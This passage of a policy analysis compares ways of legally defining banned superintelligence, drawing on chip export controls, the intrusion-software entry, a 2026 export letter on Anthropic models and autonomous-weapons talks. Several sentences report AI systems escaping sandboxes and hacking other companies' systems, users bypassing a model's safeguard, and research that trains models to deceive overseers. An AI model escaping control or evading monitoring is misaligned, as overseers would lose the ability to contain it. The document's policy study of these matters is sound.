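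In Britain, a defendant would rely on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law. The European Court of Human Rights reads it as requiring the law to define offences clearly enough for people to foresee what is criminal, if necessary with a lawyer's help. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague for him to know which products only pharmacists could sell. He lost, partly because, as a professional retailer, he could have taken legal advice.

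AI companies can afford excellent lawyers, but Larkfield's would have no earlier rulings to consult, whereas Cantoni's could have looked up French rulings on similar products. Courts usually clarify a vague offence over many cases, and the European Court of Human Rights accepts that, but supporters of the ban hope there will never be many ASI cases. Even a successful challenge would not remove the offence, since British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They could interpret clause 3 narrowly, or declare it incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

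### A ban that may cover products on sale

Prosecutors could rely on performance tests under the first limb of the Sanders–Casar definition, which has no control element. The danger is that this limb covers too much.

The bill's opponents have some evidence for this. According to Axios, OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scher and colleagues use that term for systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. If Brockman was right, the sponsors' first wording, "match or exceed", would have prohibited Astra. OpenAI has a better defence under the published text, which covers a system only if it exceeds humans at most tasks.

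Whether a model exceeds human performance at most tasks depends on which humans the court compares it with. A model tested on 100 tasks might beat the average adult at 85 of them, a trained professional at 55 and the world's best performer at 20. It would then exceed human performance at most tasks if the standard were the average adult or the professional, but fall well short if it were the best performer. Each side could find an expert to support the standard that helps its case. The choice of tasks matters too, since a list with more coding and fewer practical judgements would raise all three scores.

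The bill treats systems on either side of the borderline very differently. Stan reports that it would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until the new department had enough staff and clear rules, after which companies could apply for a charter to build and sell them. No charter could make ASI legal. A company that misjudged the word "most" could therefore go from running a licensed business to committing a federal crime.

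Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. He relies mainly on its separate list of precursor traits, which includes the capacity to automate AI research, and the sponsors' own September press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects that the ban rests "largely on predictions about what AI might become". His objection applies to the limb about destroying humanity, but not to the first limb, which depends on what a system can do now.

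The sponsors have mostly defended stopping today's developers. In a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar says AI models are already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". According to the release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their AI escaped and hacked into other companies' systems. Sanders told reporters that when you are racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes." On this view, a law that stopped today's leading companies would be working as intended.

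That is a coherent reason for a pause but a poor one for leaving the boundary of a 20-year offence uncertain, especially as the bill's pause would stop the same companies based on a number they can calculate in advance. If the sponsors want to prohibit current models permanently, they could write that into the bill. Otherwise, they need to specify whose performance a system must exceed to be prohibited.

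### When the accused is a government

A treaty body has no jury and usually cannot arrest anyone. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China, the two states whose cheating would matter most, would also be the only initial members of the Executive Council. A majority vote would require both members, so an accused member could block any finding against itself unless the rules took away its vote. If they did, the other member would decide alone. Adding members would help, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that the agreement can change quickly.

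The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this more carefully. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site where it suspects cheating. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. This is a good model in principle, but in the convention's first 25 years no state asked for a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

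Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections among the ways to locate AI chips, along with intelligence work, power monitoring and whistle-blowers. An inspector would look for violations such as a training run above the limit or an undeclared cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (widely used Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025). Nobody would have to show that the accused state had built an AI able to destroy humanity. The treaty that the British bill tells ministers to seek would be harder to enforce, because it would prohibit "ASI systems" directly as well as restricting precursors. A government accused of building one could raise every argument open to Larkfield, and could refuse to give foreign experts access to the model.

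States can disagree about the facts even when a treaty sets a measurable limit. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that broke the limit. Russia denied it and later gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The treaty had a joint commission to discuss such complaints but no judge to rule on them. The United States withdrew in 2019.

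Five years would be far too long for an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped work on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a state that cheated during a long dispute could build a commanding lead. They want each party to be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", and they give special weight to what the United States and China find themselves. In practice, each of the two would probably decide alone whether the other had broken the agreement, using intelligence it might refuse to share. Smaller members would have to choose whom to believe. A state that never joined could not be in breach, although the coalition might still act to stop its AI projects.

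## How export control lists define dual-use items

For decades, governments have defined dangerous technology in export law mostly by what can be measured. A control list is an official list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for export. A typical entry covers machine tools, which can shape parts for airliners or fighter jets. It describes a tool by how accurately it cuts and along how many axes, and officials assess the danger when they decide whether to grant a licence.

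### From description to licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 governments that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its *Best Practice Documents* (2018) include criteria for choosing which items to list. An item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Governments then consider whether other countries can supply it, whether they can effectively control its export, whether another regime already covers it, and whether they can give it a "clear and objective specification".

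Governments therefore consider danger when they choose which items to list, but the wording they adopt usually doesn't mention it. An AI system able to defeat human control would easily be important enough to list, but that description would not work as a specification.

The members agree on changes to the list by consensus, and each government puts the list into its own law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains the Commerce Control List. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. The letter D would stand for software, and E for technology, which in export law means technical information.

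An exporter first classifies the item, usually by comparing its data sheet with the entries on the control list, and can ask BIS for a ruling if the classification is unclear. The exporter then checks whether the matching entry requires a licence for the destination and whether any exception applies. Officials consider the customer and the likely use only when they review the licence application.

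The simplest limits come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 governments. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports whatever their purpose, so the restriction applies to satellite launchers as well as ballistic missiles.

The regime also specifies how exporters must measure range and payload. An exporter must calculate a rocket's range assuming full tanks, no wind and the trajectory that carries it farthest. A rocket that can carry 1,000 kg only 250 km still meets the threshold if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km. The exporter must also ignore operational restrictions and the limits of data links, so programming a long-range drone to turn back early doesn't bring it under the threshold. Clause 3 of ControlAI's bill has no comparable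 rule about the restraints on an AI system.

### Scoring a chip

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it rewrote the entry. The new text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts that as two operations, so the formula starts with a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

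Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

The entry covers any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, and the H100 scores more than three times that.

BIS anticipated most of the objections an exporter might raise about how a chip's score is calculated. If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The speed used is the theoretical peak, which BIS assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its own literature. Exporters must leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. Someone without technical training could therefore classify an H100 using the manufacturer's published figures and basic arithmetic.

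In the introduction to the rule, BIS explains that it is concerned about these chips because it expects China to use them to train AI for weapons design, military planning and cyberattacks. But exporters do not have to assess any of this to classify a chip.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. It stops buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. If Nvidia split the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold. But the H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so each smaller chip would still have a density of about 19.5. The entry covers any data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600, so all four would need a licence.

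### Designing to the limit

An exporter who knows exactly where a limit lies can design a product to fall just below it. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a stated range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. Nvidia did something similar with its chips for China:

| Chip | TPP | Speed of links to other chips | Covered by the October 2022 entry? | Covered by the October 2023 entry? |
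|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The 2022 entry applied only to chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100 without reducing their processing power, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS found that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in 2023 it removed the condition about links.

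Nvidia then designed the H20. The 2023 entry's lower band, for less powerful data-centre chips, starts at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9. It also has very fast memory, which helps a chip run trained AI models, but the entry didn't measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

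Nvidia's sales of the A800 and H800 to China were legal. The two chips show how much a limit can miss when it is based on the wrong property. BIS took a year to correct the mistake, and the 2023 limits then forced Nvidia to sell China a much slower processor.

The technical measures used in control lists can also become outdated. For years the United States rated computers by a formula called composite theoretical performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that officials gave it up because cheap processors had improved so much that the formula no longer distinguished ordinary commercial systems from the specialised supercomputers that mattered for national security.

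BIS has since added memory speed to its tests. Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), BIS will consider exports to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 as an example. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm the figures. No evaluator can offer this kind of advance verification for loss of control.

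The H200 scores about the same as the H100, so BIS would previously have presumed that it should refuse a licence. The entry describing the chip did not have to change when the policy changed substantially, because a government can revise its view of the danger without redefining the item.

### Two attempts to list AI itself

In January 2020 BIS listed a type of AI software. The entry covered programs "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of AI that is good at recognising images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data automatically. The software also had to do four things:

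1. let the user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface;
2. adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on those examples;
4. use the trained network to find similar objects by matching their rotational patterns.

An expert could check these features by running the program and reading its code. The entry required a licence for any program with all four features, however poorly it worked, but not for an excellent program that matched objects by some other method. BIS put the entry in a temporary category, 0Y521, where entries lapse after a year unless the government extends them.

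The second attempt covered far more powerful systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of advanced AI models. The entry covered models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, the threshold that Biden's executive order had used for reporting. The bureau wanted to control weights because a thief can copy them and instantly send them anywhere in the world.

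The entry exempted models with published weights, as export controls generally exempt published material. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A company could therefore need a licence to send its weights to a data centre abroad but not to let a customer in that country use the model.

The number of operations used to train a model is harder to verify than a chip's speed. A laboratory can test a chip without help from its maker. A model's weights show its size but not how much data the developer used to train it, so an inspector would need the developer's records to calculate the number of operations.

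BIS never enforced the entry. Two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, but in practice it only promised not to enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally remove ECCN 4E091 until 19 November 2026.

### How purpose comes back in

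Control lists also use criteria that are less objective than the chip formula. Many entries cover parts or software "specially designed" for a listed item, and the Wassenaar Arrangement defines "intrusion software" partly by its ability to get past protective measures.

American regulations define "specially designed" in two stages. The first covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance in the control list entry, or if it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use with a listed item. This would cover almost every screw in a missile, so the second stage exempts ordinary fasteners, parts equivalent to those in an unlisted product already in production, and parts developed for both listed and unlisted products.

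A maker who relies on that last exception must prove it with documents from the time of development. Two identical brackets can therefore have different legal statuses if only one company kept evidence that it also intended its bracket for tractors. Like the intentional offence in the British AI bill, the test depends on the developer's purpose, but an exporter can show an official the bracket and its design papers.

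The chip entry also depends on purpose. It leaves out chips that score below 4,800 if they are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, which excludes most gaming hardware. Factories that make or package certain advanced chips for a designer the government hasn't approved must presume that the chips are covered, unless they can rebut the presumption in one of a few ways. Morrison Foerster report that BIS narrowed those ways in November 2026. BIS requires the presumption because a factory may not know how a customer's finished chip will perform.

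Catch-all controls apply to items that are not on any list. An exporter can sell an ordinary industrial pump to a foreign waterworks without a licence, but needs one if it knows that a buyer will use the pump to make chemical weapons. In American law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the buyer will do this, and officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the exporter deliberately avoided finding out.

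The government can also remove any doubt by writing to the exporter. Under the "is informed" procedure, BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item, customer or destination. The duty starts only when the company is told, which gives it fair notice. BIS sent Nvidia such a letter about the H20, and another about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, some weeks before it added general limits to the list. Officials can use a letter to act quickly on a suspicion and work out a measurable description later.

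### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this procedure against an AI model for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a more restricted model called Claude Mythos 5. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company requiring a licence for any export of either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

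Officials believed that users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere using the models.

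The letter cited two legal powers. One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, a catch-all control that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

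According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick's letter identified the models by name, as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". It didn't describe them by training compute, test scores or any other property. The names left no doubt about which models the letter covered, but other developers couldn't tell whether their own models might be next, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the names what it would have to change.

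The legal basis was doubtful for other reasons. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for excluding a Canadian accountant. It was also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, because a user receives answers and never sees the weights or the code. BIS had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The department might argue that foreign companies can train a rival model on the answers and so gradually extract the technology. The Harvard essay considers this a stretch, since the regulations don't treat the possibility of access to technology as a release of it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

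Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and he later withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to.

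The episode shows how fast a government can act when it doesn't have to define anything. But Anthropic's customers lost both models because of a risk assessment that outsiders could not check. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could next identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them in the temporary 0Y521 category. BIS would then have to find a number that separates a dangerous model from a harmless one, which it avoided doing in June.

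### Chips and models since November 2026

No entry on the American list now covers the weights of general-purpose AI models, and the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have ended. The rule of 19 November 2026 that removed ECCN 4E091 also expanded the controls on chips. It requires a licence to export or pass on advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

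"Large" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 758 H100s. Chips in linked data centres are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading them over several buildings.

BIS attached this duty to the supply of the chips and avoided declaring all remote access an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. A supplier still has to find out who the data centre's customers are, which is harder than checking product literature, but it has a definite number to ask about.

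The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the same AI chips as before. President Trump has told the government to change its terminology. According to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), the State Department has extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles, but not to legal language. The new name doesn't affect who needs a licence, because the entry identifies the chips by their scores.

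### Why this suits transfers better than creation

A control list makes violations much easier to prove by leaving danger out of its descriptions of items. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully exports a listed item without a licence can go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. If someone smuggles H100s to China, prosecutors have to prove what the chips were, where they went, that there was no licence and that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. They don't have to prove that the chips would have helped the Chinese army, so expert testimony doubting this would not help the defence.

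*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) identifies three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments know whom to direct the controls against, can control the transfer of technology between countries, and can define the items. All three fit a ban on creating ASI poorly. The ban applies to everyone, friendly or not. A company could build and run the system in one building, without any transfer between countries. ASI also doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure it as a laboratory measures a batch of chips.

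Lists can also be too broad without banning harmless sales, because a licence is available. If the chip entry covers a harmless sale to a university, the university applies for a licence and waits, and officials can approve the sale based on what they know about the university. A permanent ban has no licensing stage, so anything its definition covers by mistake is illegal. This pushes drafters to write the danger into the definition itself, which brings back the control element and its problems of proof.

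A limit that is too loose is also easier to correct in export control. China gained some powerful chips when Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, but BIS then rewrote the entry. If a developer built ASI just below a badly chosen limit, there might be no chance to rewrite the rule. A very low limit, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, reduces that danger but bans more harmless work.

The method is easier to apply to what developers need to build ASI. Chips exist before the system does, and most developers have to buy or rent them.

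## Two earlier definitions built on escaping control: intrusion software and autonomous weapons

Before anyone drafted a ban on ASI, governments had tried to define two other technologies by their ability to escape or defeat control. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists mostly describe items by measurable properties, agreed to list hacking software that gets past a computer's defences. In 2018, at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China defined such weapons partly as impossible to switch off, and called for a ban on their use. The United States took more than eight years to put the software entry into force, and the weapons talks have still not produced a binding rule.

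### Software designed to get past defences

The Wassenaar members wanted to control sales of the spyware that police forces and intelligence agencies use. They called it "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) gives popular names for it, including "state trojans" and "lawful malware". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) contains the full definition.

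A program counts as intrusion software only if its makers built or adapted it specifically to avoid the notice of "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". It must also take or change data, or divert a program from its normal course so that it runs external instructions. Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing.

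The words about avoiding and defeating are a control element, and they work better than clause 3 of ControlAI's bill in two ways. First, an expert can test the software against a firewall in a laboratory, whereas nobody can run such a test against the British army. Second, the definition depends on what the makers designed the software to do, so a program doesn't stop being intrusion software when antivirus companies learn to recognise it.

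But the definition doesn't mention permission. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and find the weaknesses before criminals do, and the testers use the same methods as the criminals:

| Program | Designed to get past protection? | Takes or changes data, or diverts a program? | Intrusion software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware that police install on a suspect's phone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
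| Attack code that a tester uses on a client's network, with the client's consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debugger, which programmers use to find faults | Sometimes | Yes | No, because a note excludes it |
| Ordinary backup program | No | Yes | No |

The drafters saw part of this problem. Besides debuggers, they excluded copy-protection software and programs that track lost equipment.

They also left intrusion software itself off the control list. The entries cover equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it. A spyware company would need a licence to export the console from which officers run the spyware, but not to export the copy installed on a suspect's phone. This was sensible, because otherwise a suspect who took the phone abroad would be exporting a controlled item. However, a further entry covered the technical information needed to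 develop intrusion software, which security researchers routinely exchange.

### Almost 300 comments

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to put the entries into American law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. BIS said that the entries included penetration testing products, and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It would normally have refused a licence for any product that could exploit zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

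An engineer in Texas who found a flaw in a South Korean phone would probably have needed a licence to explain privately to the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it. She could have published the same explanation without a licence, even though criminals could then read it, because export controls exempt published material. Telling a foreign colleague in the next office could also have counted as an export.

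BIS admitted that it didn't know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said the entries were too broad and failed to describe, in technical terms, the items that governments wanted to control. Others complained of a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, or warned that the control on technology could cripple security research. Members of Congress, academics and civil society groups also raised concerns. The United States decided that amending its own rule wouldn't be enough, and in 2016 and 2017 it went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

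### Repairs around the definition

The members published three main changes in December 2017. They added the words "command and control" to the entries for equipment and software, to aim them more precisely at tools with malicious uses. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, which would have protected the engineer in Texas. They also exempted products that only deliver basic software updates.

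The members narrowed the rule by changing what the entries control and by exempting certain activities. They left the definition of intrusion software unchanged, so a tester's attack code still meets it.

BIS made a further fix in October 2021 with a rule that created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence, but it is much narrower for governments and private customers in countries such as China and Russia. It also takes account of permission, which the definition had left out. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator".

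BIS delayed the rule until 7 March 2022 (Mohawk Global, *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March*, 2022). After another round of comments, it issued a final version that May (KPMG, *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items*, 2022).

European governments had applied the 2013 wording years earlier, and it was of some use against spyware companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments. The company then had to seek approval for individual sales outside Europe. The Italian authorities could look at who was buying the software, so they didn't have to decide how dangerous it was in itself.

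### Researchers who build what the law forbids

A law that defines prohibited AI by its ability to evade oversight is likely to cover people who study evasion. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive its overseers to test whether their monitoring would catch it. A company might also improve a model's hacking skills to test its own sandbox. Under ControlAI's bill, work meant to improve a precursor skill such as hacking can count as work designed to facilitate ASI, and the bill has no general exemption for defensive research. The bill will probably draw the same complaints that BIS received, from much the same people.

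A criminal ban with no licensing stage would make those complaints harder to answer. It would need a research exemption in the statute itself, but every AI company could describe its work as research. Drafters could limit the exemption to small models or regulator-approved laboratories, but then size or approval would determine which work is lawful.

The comparison is weaker on design. Spyware is built to get past antivirus products, whereas supporters of an ASI ban mostly fear systems that learn to evade control without anyone intending it. The 2013 definition probably doesn't cover the OpenAI agents that escaped a sandbox in July 2026, because OpenAI hadn't designed them to escape, though it might cover attack code that the agents wrote along the way. An AI law that required evasive design would miss such accidents, but without that requirement, a system's status would again depend on how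 strong its opponents were.

General-purpose models do not fit the entry well in any case. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models because users might get one of them to find software flaws, but it cited legal powers other than the entry.

The 2013 drafters could also compare their wording with spyware already on the market and with the testing tools they wanted to exempt, and they still got it wrong. The drafters of an ASI ban have no example of what they want to prohibit.

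### Weapons that nobody can switch off

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol. The member states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, for most of that time in a Group of Governmental Experts.

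For years, delegations to the talks on autonomous weapons couldn't agree on what they were discussing. A United Nations summary of the April 2018 meeting records that some thought the talks did not concern existing weapons, while others thought autonomous weapons already existed.

China submitted a paper to that meeting. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five features by which it defined an autonomous weapon:

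1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. It has "impossibility for termination", so that "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
4. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

The third and fifth features closely resemble parts of the later AI definitions. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill mentions "subverting shutdown commands", and S. 2938 covers software that modifies itself in ways that could evade human control.

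Very few weapons have all five features. An ordinary anti-personnel landmine arguably has the first four, since it kills whoever steps on it and nobody can turn it off from a distance, but it doesn't learn. A drone with an off switch would fall outside the definition even if it learned and chose its own targets.

China's wording doesn't make clear whether "no way to terminate" refers to a drone's design or to the conditions it meets in battle. If the operator can recall a drone only by radio and the enemy jams the signal, nobody can stop the drone, even though its designers gave it a recall command.

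The British Ministry of Defence also adopted a definition that no weapon of the time came close to meeting, but it did so with a capability element. An autonomous weapon had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Army Technology reports that the ministry distinguished such weapons from automated ones, which follow programmed rules. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and asked the government to change it within eight months. The campaign group Article 36 wrote in *Lords AI committee* that the definition placed autonomous weapons "in the realm of science fiction".

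An officer can now type an objective into a language model in ordinary English and get back a workable plan, and a court might well decide that such a model understands higher-level intent. A definition that covered nothing in 2018 could therefore cover a good deal today, with no change to its wording. Drafters who set a capability threshold for ASI far above current systems, to avoid alarming the industry, should expect the same to happen to their definition, probably in less time.

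By 2024 the government had stopped offering its own definition. In a Lords debate that April (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024), a speaker understood ministers to be using NATO's definition of "autonomous" and complained that it left terms such as "goals" and "unpredictable" unexplained. One reason for not offering a definition, according to *Building a smarter smartbomb* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024), was that ministers feared it would become the basis of a treaty, which hostile states could use to constrain British research while secretly breaking it. Computer Weekly reports that the defence minister Lord Minto said an early treaty "would be a gift to our adversaries". Governments that want to stay free to build superintelligence have the same reason to avoid defining it.

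### A ban on what no army wants

On 13 April 2018, a few days after submitting its paper, China told the meeting that it wanted a protocol against fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed China to a list of 26 countries that supported a ban. China's proposal would have banned the use of such weapons but still allowed countries to develop them. Also on 13 April, according to Kania, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

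Kania argues that banning weapons with all five features would be symbolic and would implicitly make every other autonomous weapon look legitimate. Generals want weapons they can control, and she thinks China's armed forces care about this more than most, because their command culture is centralized and they hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. China would therefore lose nothing by giving up a weapon that nobody could stop and that killed at random. The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary defines an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

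China defended the narrow approach in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which repeats the five features. The paper argues that a general prohibition might undermine legitimate defence, and that widening the discussion will make it harder "to get any outcome". It recommends the convention's protocol on blinding lasers as a model.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best evidence for a narrow ban. It prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but allowed those that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs. Even this narrow ban covered weapons that some armies wanted. A Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser, the ZM-87, that same year, and the United States had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes. The protocol therefore made governments give something up, which a ban on weapons with all five of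 China's features would hardly do.

A weak ban can still be worth having if governments strengthen it later, and they find it easier to amend a treaty than to start one. But China's proposal hasn't been adopted either, so nobody knows whether the other military powers would accept even a ban this weak.

### Human control as a duty

Most governments at the talks have instead moved towards describing autonomous weapons in neutral terms and then requiring the people who use them to keep control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this description even if its operator could easily switch it off.

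Two of the features in China's definition then reappear as things that governments should prevent, and the draft replaces the other two that concern control with limits on use:

| Concern | China's definition of an unacceptable weapon | Draft text of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping it | Nobody can terminate it once it has started | States should ensure that they can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself |
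| Learning | It expands its abilities beyond human expectations | States should ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention |
| Targets | It kills regardless of conditions and targets | States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks |
| Human involvement | None during the whole task | States should keep it under a responsible chain of command |

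A duty to have a working off switch makes a breach easier to prove. Under China's definition, an accuser would have to show that there was no way at all to stop a weapon. With a duty in place, the accuser could instead ask the army to demonstrate the switch, and an army that had never fitted one could not do so. A broken switch would be a breach even if the weapon was otherwise harmless. However, the draft's wording is weak, because it says that states "should" take these measures. Its opening lines also say that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

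The draft combines these duties with prohibitions in what diplomats call the two-tier approach. According to Reuters (2026), governments would ban autonomous weapons that do not comply with existing international law and regulate the others. The relevant law is international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict and requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

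The upper tier adds little to international humanitarian law (IHL), and most of what is new is in the duties. The tier prohibits using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully, but armies are already forbidden to use these. It also prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit "as required by IHL".

China also proposes two tiers, unacceptable and acceptable weapons. An unacceptable weapon, which the ban would cover, has all five features. An acceptable one is always under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. A drone that distinguished soldiers from civilians but couldn't be recalled would fit neither tier. The draft by the GGE on LAWS has no such gap, because its duties apply to every weapon that meets the neutral description.

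### The Review Conference of November 2026

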